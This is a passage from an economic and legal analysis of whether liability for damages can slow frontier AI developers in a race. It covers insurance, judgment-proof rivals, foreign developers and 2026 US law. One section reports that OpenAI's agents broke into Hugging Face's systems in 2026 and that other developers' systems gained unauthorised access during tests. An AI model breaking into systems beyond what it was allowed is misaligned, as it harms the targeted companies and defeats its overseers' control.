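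In the middle row of the prize table, a month's delay costs Anthropic $38 billion. To justify that cost, the delay would have to cut the risk by 16 percentage points if a court could take only the $237 billion, or by 2.5 points if it could take the company's full value of $1.5 trillion. The true figure probably lies between the two. A company that survives a disaster can sell new shares or borrow against future profits to pay a judgment, but investors would pay much less for shares in a company that had just caused a catastrophe.

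Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. As the company spends its cash on rented chips, less is left to compensate victims, who in a bankruptcy would have to share the remainder with suppliers and lenders. Going public gave Anthropic more to lose and so made it easier to deter, but that effect will fade if the company spends the proceeds on developing AI faster.

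Alphabet and Meta have more to lose outside the AI race. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, notes that each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He asks whether a large developer could pay a judgment of about $20 billion, and companies like these clearly could.

He chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several policies. AI developers seem to have far less cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower.

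Developers may already be insured against ordinary accidents under three kinds of policy. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay when an AI agent gives wrong information or makes an unauthorised transaction. General liability insurance might pay if a model built into a physical product injures someone, and a few cyber policies might pay if an agent creates a security hole. Brokers expect these policies to cover most of the losses seen so far, but few of the policies mention AI, so insurers can dispute a claim. More insurers are also adding AI exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in late 2025.

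Little insurance is available for catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they also limit the payment for any single event. Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company also describes the AI insurance market as nascent and says it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

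Insurance gives victims more to collect, but because the insurer pays, a developer has less reason to take care unless its premium depends on how careful it is.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, doubts that raising liability would keep improving safety. He thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care, because money can buy only so much useful safety work. He treats this as a reason for a cap. In a race, though, reducing activity is much of the goal, and a developer that waits a month has done so.

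### Lawsuits over the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other developers, including Anthropic and Google, then disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access during security tests. Causation looked unusually simple in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI accepted that its agents had broken in.

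The first lawsuit came from a third party, the public interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). It sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. It says OpenAI switched off the filters that restrict harmful hacking and then failed to supervise the agents carefully (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). LASST also claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

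Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the response to the break-in and is not a party to the case. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision gives that argument some support, since it let a doctors' association sue an insurer on similar grounds.

A broader suit followed on 12 November. Four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of SpaceX, from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They too say they had to divert resources from other work. Much of their case rests on the companies' own statements, some of which are listed in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. In one, Amodei suggested in 2025 that there was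 a 25 percent chance that AI leads to disastrous outcomes. Such statements could also help a future plaintiff prove that a harm was foreseeable.

Neither case is likely to add much money to expected liability. Both rely on California's unfair competition law, under which private plaintiffs can win an injunction or recover money that a defendant took from them, but not damages. The break-ins also seem to have caused little bodily injury or property damage, the harms that negligence law most readily compensates. They resemble the near misses for which Weil proposes punitive damages.

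An injunction could still be expensive because of the delay. In the example, an order that stopped one developer for a month would cost it $17 billion. Even a 5 percent chance of such an order would have an expected cost of $850 million, probably far more than the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems. An order against all five companies would cost each of them less because their chances against one another would stay the same, though other rivals would gain. It is uncertain whether a court would halt a whole industry at the request of four advocacy groups.

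### If the lead is short-lived

All this assumes a prize that a developer either wins or loses. If rivals catch up within months, delaying a model's release costs a developer little more than some sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. If a month's delay cost the company a whole month's revenue, the loss would be a third of the $17 billion in the example. The lost profit would be only about $0.6 billion, based on the adjusted operating margin of 11 percent that Mowshowitz gives for the quarter.

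If claimants were certain to collect $237 billion from the developer after a catastrophe, a month that cost $0.6 billion would need to lower the risk of catastrophe by only about a quarter of a percentage point to break even. Even if the developer escaped payment half the time, the month would need to lower the risk by only about half a percentage point.

These figures may be too high, because older models keep earning money while a new one is tested. They may also be too low, because customers who leave during the delay may not return and because Anthropic's revenue had grown 47 percent over the previous quarter. But in a pure winner-take-all race, the same month of delay costs a company of this value $77 billion, more than a hundred times as much. Disagreement about whether damages can slow developers is therefore largely disagreement about what kind of race this is, and the size of past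 awards makes little difference by comparison.

If the end of the race does bring a decisive advantage, both views could be right at different times. Liability would influence this year's releases but lose that influence as developers got closer to the prize.

### Frequent harms

Four of the five large cases above arose from many smaller losses to smokers, car owners, opioid users and people who sprayed weedkiller. The fifth, Deepwater Horizon, was a single disaster. It may therefore be a mistake to judge liability by its effect on catastrophes.

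Suppose a model harms 20,000 people a year and its developer pays each of them $500,000, for a total of $10 billion. A month of testing that prevented a fifth of those injuries would save the developer $2 billion in the first year. If the same testing also lowered the chance of a $500 billion judgment by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer had a 50% chance of paying it, the expected saving would be $250 million. Preventing the ordinary injuries would therefore give the developer eight times as much financial reason to wait. The developer could also easily afford to pay for those injuries, and claims would arrive while managers still remembered the decisions that led to them.

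Such claims would not outweigh a $17 billion loss in the expected prize, but they would easily outweigh $0.6 billion of lost profit. Their effect on catastrophes is less certain. A developer held liable for bad medical advice will test for it, but that testing may do nothing to stop its agents from attacking a power grid. Some precautions, such as better supervision of agents, would help with both. Trout expects less from added pressure on ordinary accidents, since customers already punish companies for unsafe products and insurers already bear much of the cost.

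### Reputation and the cost of capital

Expected damages can reduce a company's market value long before its liability is settled. BP's shares lost about half their value, some $90 billion, in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, when nobody yet knew what the company would owe. Bayer bought Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, for $63 billion in 2018. Within a year, after three jury verdicts over the weedkiller, all of Bayer was worth less than it had paid for Monsanto.

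AI developers might be more exposed to this pressure than oil or chemical companies because they need so much money. Anthropic's commitments exceed its cash by more than $650 billion, which it will have to cover with future revenue, borrowing or new shares. If the threat of lawsuits added one percentage point to the cost of $300 billion of financing, Anthropic would pay $3 billion more a year, even if no plaintiff ever proved causation. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures by AI agents to affect investors partly through legal liability and tighter regulation. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing suggests that safety concerns can already affect when a developer raises money.

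It is hard to tell how much of this effect comes from liability. Investors sold BP's shares because of the spill itself as well as the lawsuits, and a developer whose model caused a disaster would lose customers and face new rules even if nobody could sue it.

Anthropic's offering is a small test. The company set a price range of $70 to $78 on 10 November. Two days later the four nonprofits asked a court to stop it from developing new models. On 18 November Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at $83 each, and they rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows. Demand might have been stronger without the lawsuit, but investors who had read 93 pages of risks and knew that five leading developers were in court still paid more than the top of the original price range.

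## Whether liability hands the lead to reckless firms with few assets

Liability that slows a rich leader but not a poor rival might let the rival win with a less safe system. How likely that is depends on the size of the lead and on how unequal the two developers are.

### Why firms that cannot pay take more risk

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a judgment-proof injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident costing others $100,000 as if it cost only $30,000. Suppose a precaution costs $4,000 and cuts the chance of such an accident from 10 to 4 percent. It prevents an expected loss of $6,000, so it is worth taking. How much it saves the injurer depends on the injurer's assets and on the legal rule:

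| Injurer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| $50,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| $100,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |

Under strict liability, the injurer needs about $67,000 in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. Under negligence, $40,000 is enough, because a careful injurer owes nothing even after an accident. Shavell proves more generally that some injurers who would take too little care under strict liability take proper care under negligence.

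A firm that could not pay for all the harm it might cause may also take on activities that are not worth their risk. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. If the plant had a 1 percent chance of doing $5 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $50 million, but the utility would expect to pay no more than $1 million of it.

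Such firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise never have to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can weaken the incentive to take care.

One effect works in the opposite direction. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, any money the firm saved by skipping precautions would be lost in the accident anyway, so precautions effectively cost it slightly less than it spends on them. Trout notes that this matters little when accidents are rare. A 1 percent chance of disaster lowers the effective cost by only about 1 percent.

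Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a company can put a hazardous activity into a subsidiary so that victims can usually collect only what the subsidiary owns. Bankruptcy can also cancel debts that a company cannot pay. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues note in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* that before a 2008 ruling against Apex Oil, US courts had let companies use bankruptcy to escape even their duty to clean up polluted sites.

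Some disasters cost more than any company could pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would just about cover the hurricane damage, but no AI developer could pay for the pandemic.

### A race between unequal rivals

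In the simple two-developer race, break-even safety rises with the damages a developer expects to pay, so a rich developer can have a higher break-even than a poor one. The following derivation is new, as is the earlier one for equal rivals.

Write b1 for the leader's break-even safety and b2 for the follower's. Neither will go below its own break-even to win. If the follower stops at b2, the leader can win with a safety of b2 + lead, and it will want to as long as that is at least b1. The leader therefore stays ahead if

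lead ≥ b1 − b2.

If its lead is smaller, the leader stops at b1, and the follower wins with a safety just below b1 − lead.

Suppose liability gives any developer it reaches a break-even of 0.2. This happens when damages exceed the share of the prize that the winner keeps after a disaster by a quarter of the prize. A developer that liability does not reach has a break-even of 0. The winner's safety is then:

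| Lead | Neither liable | Both liable | Only the leader liable | Only the follower liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 (follower wins) | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 (follower wins) | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Liability that reaches only the leader makes the follower win whether the lead is 0.15 or 0.05. With a lead of 0.15, the fear about reckless rivals is justified, because the chance of disaster rises from 85 to 95 percent. With a lead of 0.05, it falls from 95 to 85 percent. In that case, the leader refuses to go below a safety level of 0.2, so the follower can win at just under 0.15 and has no reason to cut safety further.

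In general, if b2 is 0, liability for the leader alone raises the risk when the lead is between half of b1 and b1. It lowers the risk when the lead is smaller and has no effect when the lead is larger. It can reduce the winner's safety by at most b1. So if the prize is so large that damages barely affect the leader, liability for the leader alone cannot make the winner much less safe either.

The last column shows that the winner is safer because the follower is liable. A judgment-proof leader with a liable follower can be as safe as it could if both were liable, and it will be, as long as a disaster would cost it some of the prize. If the only liable developer is as likely to be behind as ahead, the winner's safety averages 0.2 at both of the smaller leads, which is better than with no liability. One-sided liability therefore raises the overall risk only if the firms with assets are usually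 ahead.

Liability can make the race riskier than it would be without courts only if the follower is also much poorer than the leader, with b2 less than half of b1. If a court would take everything either developer owned, this can't happen when the follower has at least half the leader's other assets. Sometimes less is enough. With a prize of $1 trillion and a leader that has $500 billion in other assets, the follower needs only $200 billion to rule out the extra risk.

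A negligence rule is less likely to change the winner. Suppose courts treat a safety level of 0.1 as reasonable care. The leader can lower its safety to 0.1 without owing anything, so with a lead of 0.15 it stays in front and wins at a safety level of 0.15. But negligence loses the advantage Shavell found for it. An injurer in his model can choose to be careful, whereas a follower in a close race loses unless it is careless, so it will ignore the legal standard whenever its assets are too small for liability to make a careless victory worthless.

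The leader might also protect itself by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no other assets. Its break-even would then fall to 0, and with a lead of 0.15 it would win at 0.15 instead of losing. In that one case, shielding assets from liability would make the world safer than leaving them exposed, though still much less safe than making both developers liable.

All this assumes that developers know their exact positions in the race, which is why a small difference in liability can reverse the result. When luck also matters, a liable leader that slows down loses only part of its chance of winning. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still reduces the overall risk.

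### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Texas provides the best evidence on what firms do when they can no longer avoid liability through bankruptcy. It had thousands of oil and gas operators, four-fifths of which took in less than about $1 million a year. An operator that went bankrupt could leave old wells unsealed. A 2001 law required every operator to have a bond, a kind of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the operator cannot.

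Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the way the rule took effect. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002, and the state regulator had already assigned the renewal months. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of similar firms in the same month, some with bonds and some without. He compared environmental outcomes before and after the change. His online appendix gives these results:

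| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | From 16.5% to 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | From 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Output of the smallest four-fifths of firms | Down about 5% |
| Unsealed wells left by departing firms, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts | Down 69% |

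Before the rule, small firms that left the industry abandoned about five times as many wells per lease as large ones did. After it, violations fell among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Boomhower's estimate of the drop in blowouts is less certain because he had only statewide totals. The drop is 51 percent when he uses Louisiana as a comparison.

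Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. This supports two parts of the argument about reckless rivals: firms that could not pay were less careful, and their protection from liability helped them keep business that safer firms would otherwise have had. But small firms never came close to taking over the industry, and the largest fifth of firms ran about three-fifths of the leases in Boomhower's data. A small driller that neglected safety gained a few poor wells, whereas a developer that neglects it in a winner-take-all race might gain the whole prize.

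Small firms could also sell their leases under the Texas rule. In the year it took effect, the smallest three-fifths of firms transferred 15.6 percent of their leases to other operators, compared with 9.0 percent in the surrounding years. Sales can also move hazards to firms with fewer assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue US wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. The wells then produce about as much as before, but their new owners are less likely to seal them. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

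Large companies can get similar protection from their own subsidiaries. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law only in the parts of the country where lower courts had been stricter with parents. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries affected by the change with others and found that the extra protection raised toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The increase was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries and seems to have come from less spending on pollution control, not from more production.

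The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study that found a larger figure, with each extra layer of corporate hierarchy associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier plants may have had more reason to add layers. The Bestfoods estimate is better causal evidence, and it suggests that protection from liability modestly reduces the care companies take.

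Whether stricter liability brings more small firms into dangerous work is harder to establish. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. A large company could avoid paying damages by handing the dangerous task to a small one, which might no longer exist when workers fell ill. They analysed the entry of small firms across the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts became stricter, and linked the change in liability to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. But entry might also have risen for other reasons. For example, if liability raises existing firms' costs and so pushes up prices, it can attract newcomers that are able to pay damages.

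*Accidents Waiting to Happen* examines accidental releases of pollution in US states, which adopted strict liability for hazardous waste at different times. It finds that the rule made releases rarer and less severe. This result holds only when the analysis allows for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted the rule. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. As in the race with a small lead, a rule that affected firms unequally could still reduce the total risk.

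### Could a poor rival win the AI race?

The harmful case requires a developer that is close behind the leader and has far fewer assets. In mid-2025 there were several candidates. Trout thought a $20 billion judgment would probably bankrupt startups such as Mistral, then worth about $6 billion, and Imbue, worth about $1 billion. He also included Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, though he thought it was the startup most likely to be able to raise more money. Anthropic's cash has since grown to several times $20 billion.

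Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can also draw on their businesses outside AI, and investors already valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. The ceiling on break-even safety shows how these differences would matter if the prize were worth $1 trillion and courts always collected everything:

| Developer's other assets | Highest possible break-even safety |
|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0.33 |
| $237 billion (Anthropic's cash, public offering and private share sale) | 0.19 |
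| $10 billion | 0.01 |

If the leader had $500 billion and the follower had Anthropic's $237 billion, the follower could overtake a leader whose lead was less than 0.14. The follower's safety when it won would still be at least 0.19, higher than the winner's safety would have been without liability. Only a rival more like the one in the last row could make the outcome worse. A rival that a court cannot reach, perhaps because it is in another country, belongs in that row regardless of its assets.

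Many such rivals cannot take the lead because training costs too much for a company with only a few million dollars. Trout reports that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly 150 percent of its revenue. He estimates that the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus supercomputer were worth about $4 billion and that a planned expansion to a million chips would cost closer to $27 billion.

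But a developer that has raised billions may no longer have them. Money already spent on training is gone whether the developer wins or loses, so it does nothing to deter recklessness. A startup might raise $20 billion, spend it on rented chips and reach the end of the race owning little except its model. Much of what such a company has cannot be sold to pay victims. Trout points out that the assets of AI startups are mostly intangible, including the know-how of employees, who can leave easily because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

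The risk may therefore be greatest with a developer that has fallen slightly behind and is running out of money, because it could still overtake the leader and would have few assets left to pay damages. Even a rich developer with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's could quickly reach that position if its revenue fell short of expectations.

Small firms that can copy or steal a leading model avoid the training costs that would otherwise help keep them out of the race. If they remain a year behind, they are unlikely to win, and slowing the leader through liability would do little to change that. But they could still cause serious harm with the models they have, and liability would do little to deter them because they have few assets to lose.

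### Having little to lose and being careless

Firms with few assets have a weaker financial incentive to be careful, but some are careful anyway. The argument about reckless rivals often overlooks this by treating a lack of assets as a lack of care. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* found that, among workplaces with fewer than 100 employees, those belonging to the smallest firms had the lowest rates of worker deaths, although large workplaces were generally safer than small ones. Workplace deaths are a limited guide to harm done to outsiders, since an owner who works beside the employees may share the danger.

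Rich firms can also be reckless, as the 2026 break-ins by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suggest. Perhaps smaller developers had similar incidents and did not notice or report them, but a lack of money does not explain the known ones. Friedman quotes Musk, one of the richest people in the world, as saying he had held back on AI and humanoid robots because of the danger. Musk then decided they would arrive whether or not he took part, and said it was now "pedal to the metal".

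A rich developer that underestimates the danger may behave just like a poor one. Suppose a disaster would destroy the prize and make the winner pay damages worth a quarter of it. A developer with accurate beliefs has a break-even safety of 0.2, while one that thinks its system is half as dangerous as it is has a break-even of 0. Raising that to 0.2 would take damages of one and a half times the prize, six times as much as before. A court or legislature could try to impose such damages on a developer rich enough to pay them, but a firm with no assets will not respond to damages of any size.

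Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem at the frontier. His instinct is that Musk and Sam Altman would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He expects competition for market share and the founders' overconfidence to matter more. He also notes that the standard model of judgment-proof firms ignores the future profits and other privileges that a company would lose in bankruptcy. The prospect of losing these can make even a company with little cash cautious.

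The Texas evidence gives some reason to doubt that instinct, because drillers changed their behaviour a great deal once they had to buy cover. But insurers looked at each driller's finances and safety record before setting a price, and the drillers with the worst records left the market. The policy therefore affected careless firms as well as poor ones, which a requirement to hold cash would not do.

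## One liability rule for every domestic developer

If unequal liability can let a poorer and less careful firm take the lead, an obvious remedy is uniform liability, which applies the same rule to every developer in a jurisdiction. Suppose such a rule gives two American developers a break-even safety of 0.3, and one of them has a lead of 0.1. Without liability, the leader wins at a safety of 0.1. Under the rule, its rival won't go below 0.3, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.4 and still win. The rule slows both developers by 0.3 without changing which one wins.

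On this argument, damages can slow an industry a great deal without changing who is ahead. It depends on four conditions:

- The developers can pay similar amounts.
- Victims have a similar chance of winning a case against each of them.
- Extra safety costs each of them a similar amount of speed.
- No rival outside the rule is close behind.

### Same rule, different pressure

A common rule has less effect on a judgment-proof developer than on a rich one, but even rivals with equal assets may not be equally likely to lose in court. Suppose a disaster leaves the winner with half the prize, and a successful claim costs it as much as the whole prize. The leader runs its model on its own computers and keeps detailed logs, so victims would win nine times in ten. Its rival lets anyone download and alter its model. This makes harm harder to trace, so victims would win only six times in ten.

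Break-even safety is then 0.29 for the leader and 0.09 for the rival. If the leader's lead is 0.15, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.14. That is slightly below the 0.15 the leader would have chosen with no liability, and far below the 0.44 it could have chosen if victims had a nine-in-ten chance of winning against each developer. A legal duty to keep logs would bring the two developers' exposure to liability closer together.

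Differences in how much safety slows each developer are less worrying, because liability can then shift the lead to the developer that is better at making systems safe. Suppose both developers have a break-even of 0.4, but each unit of safety slows the leader by 1.5 units of speed and its rival by only 1. Reaching break-even slows the leader by 0.6 and the rival by 0.4, so a leader that starts only 0.1 faster loses. But the rival can win at a safety of nearly 0.5, whereas without liability the leader would have won at less than 0.07.

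A firm pays legal costs even when it wins. If defending lawsuits cost every developer $300 million a year, Anthropic could cover that with less than two days' revenue at its recent rate. A startup with a $1 billion research budget would lose almost a third of it. The free-market R Street Institute's *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* predicts that only the largest companies would survive the lawsuits and settlements.

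That prediction and the fear that liability favours firms with little to lose could both be right about the same startup, although they seem to conflict. The startup has to pay its lawyers this year, even though it could never cover the damages from a catastrophe. Lawsuits might therefore drive out some small developers without making the remaining ones careful.

### A rival abroad

American damages have little effect on a foreign developer with no assets that American courts can reach. The table adds such a developer to a race between two American developers. Uniform liability gives both American firms a break-even of 0.2, and the leader is 0.05 ahead of its American rival. Without liability, the leader would win at a safety of 0.05 in every case.

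| How far the foreign developer trails the US leader | Winner under the US rule | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Foreign developer | 0.10 |
| 0.18 | Foreign developer | 0.02 |
| 0.22 | US leader | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | US leader | 0.25 |

The foreign developer wins if it trails by less than the American break-even. When it trails by 0.10, the chance of disaster is still slightly lower than without the rule, although the US government might care more about who wins. If the foreign developer is far enough behind, the rule works as its supporters hope.

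In practice people measure these leads in months. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Jack Clark's forecast for open-source models from China allows for a gap of up to 18 months.

The delay from liability could be anything from a month of extra testing to the 19 months that Gan's model implies if labs count all the hazard they add. Gan's formula for the value of a head start gives these chances of winning for one US developer against one Chinese rival:

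| US lead before any delay | No delay | 1 month's delay | 6 months' delay | 19 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 63% | 61% | 52% | 29% |
| 18 months | 79% | 78% | 71% | 48% |

A one-month delay would make little difference to the US developer's lead. A 19-month delay would eliminate the lead, but liability is unlikely to cause a delay that long. The 19-month figure is based on a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, courts that always collect damages, and competitors that all slow down together. A US developer would accept much less delay if a rival not subject to the liability rule were catching up.

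Whether delays add up also matters. A developer with a seven-month lead might release a model every three months for two years and test each for an extra month. If it trains the next model during the tests, its lead shrinks only to six months. If each test holds up all later work, the delays total eight months over the eight releases, and the developer falls behind.

The size of the gap may depend on how fast the leader goes, because followers that learn from American publications or train on the output of American models will have less to copy if the leader slows down. Governments can also widen the gap by limiting followers' access to chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If such controls work,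 they might protect the American lead better than sparing American developers from damages would.

### Suing a foreign developer

Victims can often sue a foreign company where they were hurt. Under US Supreme Court decisions, a state's courts can hear a claim against a company based elsewhere if it deliberately sought business in the state and the injury is related to that business. If a Chinese company sells chatbot subscriptions to Texans, a Texan injured by the chatbot could probably sue it in Texas. A company that only posts a model online for anyone to download could argue that it never sought business in Texas.

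The distinction can defeat a serious claim. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers in a machine made by a British company. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer in New Jersey, because the company had sold its machines to Americans through a distributor and had not sought business in that state in particular.

A right to sue under federal law would help, since federal courts can sometimes consider a foreign company's dealings with the country as a whole. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced, would create this right and require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States.

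Weil warns that a victim who wins in court may find it hard to collect from a developer without substantial assets in the country where the injury happened. An American court can seize the developer's American bank accounts, but for most other assets the victim needs a foreign court's help. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments, including one that a Wuhan court recognised in 2017 in a dispute over a share sale, but they might be much less willing to bankrupt one of China's leading AI companies.

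Weil suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's liability judgments. Existing agreements are much weaker than he needs. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which the United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified, covers injury claims only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. A developer could argue that a foreign judgment doesn't qualify because it trained and released its model in its own country. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, on which Weil's proposal for near misses depends. China would gain something from a broader treaty, because Chinese victims could collect from American developers. But both governments would have to let foreign courts take money from companies they regard as strategically important.

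The AI LEAD Act offers a partial substitute. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover the same damages from the deployer (whoever uses or operates the system). An American business would therefore have a reason to avoid a cheap foreign model it thought unsafe. This would reduce the foreign developer's American sales, but would not deter one that expects to win the race without American customers.

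Liability has even less effect on a state-run laboratory. Many governments are immune from lawsuits, and Weil notes that officials respond more to political than to economic incentives. The same problem would arise in the United States if the government took over the country's leading AI companies.

American developers might also move abroad to escape a strict rule. But they would still owe damages to any Americans they injured, and courts could still seize whatever they kept in the United States. Moving would protect them only if they took most of their assets with them.

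### The argument from competitiveness

The R Street Institute argues that lawsuits threaten American leadership in AI because they make it safest for companies to release only products that are unlikely to get them sued. It credits America's success in digital services partly to Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It accepts that some liability is necessary, such as when a defective system causes a tangible injury, but would rather have industry set safety standards that courts then enforce.

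It also claims that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in American tort costs go to lawyers and administration. If so, that is a strong objection to using lawsuits to compensate victims, but a weaker one to using them as a deterrent, because a developer has the same reason to avoid a dollar of costs whoever receives it.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, fears that conflicting state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. He also thinks judges lack the technical expertise to apply liability consistently, and he supports a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Weil replies that the basic elements of negligence hardly vary between states. He adds that strict liability does not require specific precautions that could differ between states, so a developer has the same reason to be careful everywhere. He would also accept a single federal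 liability law.

Weil is persuasive about precautions, but states can still differ over which harms they compensate and whether they cap damages. These differences affect developers' legal bills more than they affect the race. Developers that sell nationwide can all expect claims in every state, so 50 different rules can still affect rivals equally. The exception is the fixed cost of dealing with so many rules, which burdens small firms most. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a similar point about state AI rules in general at a December 2026 panel.

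The argument from competitiveness usually assumes that a country gains by building AGI first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that racing is in a country's interest, even if that country is likely to win. They argue that a race would leave less time for safety research and might lead a country that feared domination to start a preventive war. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers.

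The case for racing can be described as a prisoner's dilemma between countries. As with rival developers, enough shared danger can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country should hold back if it expects the other to do so.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, because a country can influence its opponent through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. If they are right, domestic liability might help reassure a foreign government that American firms will not rush, though only weakly, since Congress could change the rule at any time. Someone who thinks China will race regardless still has a reason to worry about slowing American developers.

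### American law in late 2026

Most new American laws on frontier AI require audits or reports rather than payments to victims. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An Illinois law from July 2026 requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago reports in *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Such laws can still help victims, because an incident report or an audit may contain the evidence they need.

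California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, comes closer to addressing liability. An earlier version might have protected developers of certified models in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no such protection. It sets up a system for approving independent verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

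Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour, but notes that the wording is unclear. The wording doesn't limit audits to helping defendants, so a victim might use the same audit to show that a developer knew about a fault and ignored it. The provision will have little effect until the state identifies its standards, and Newsom has given officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving verifiers.

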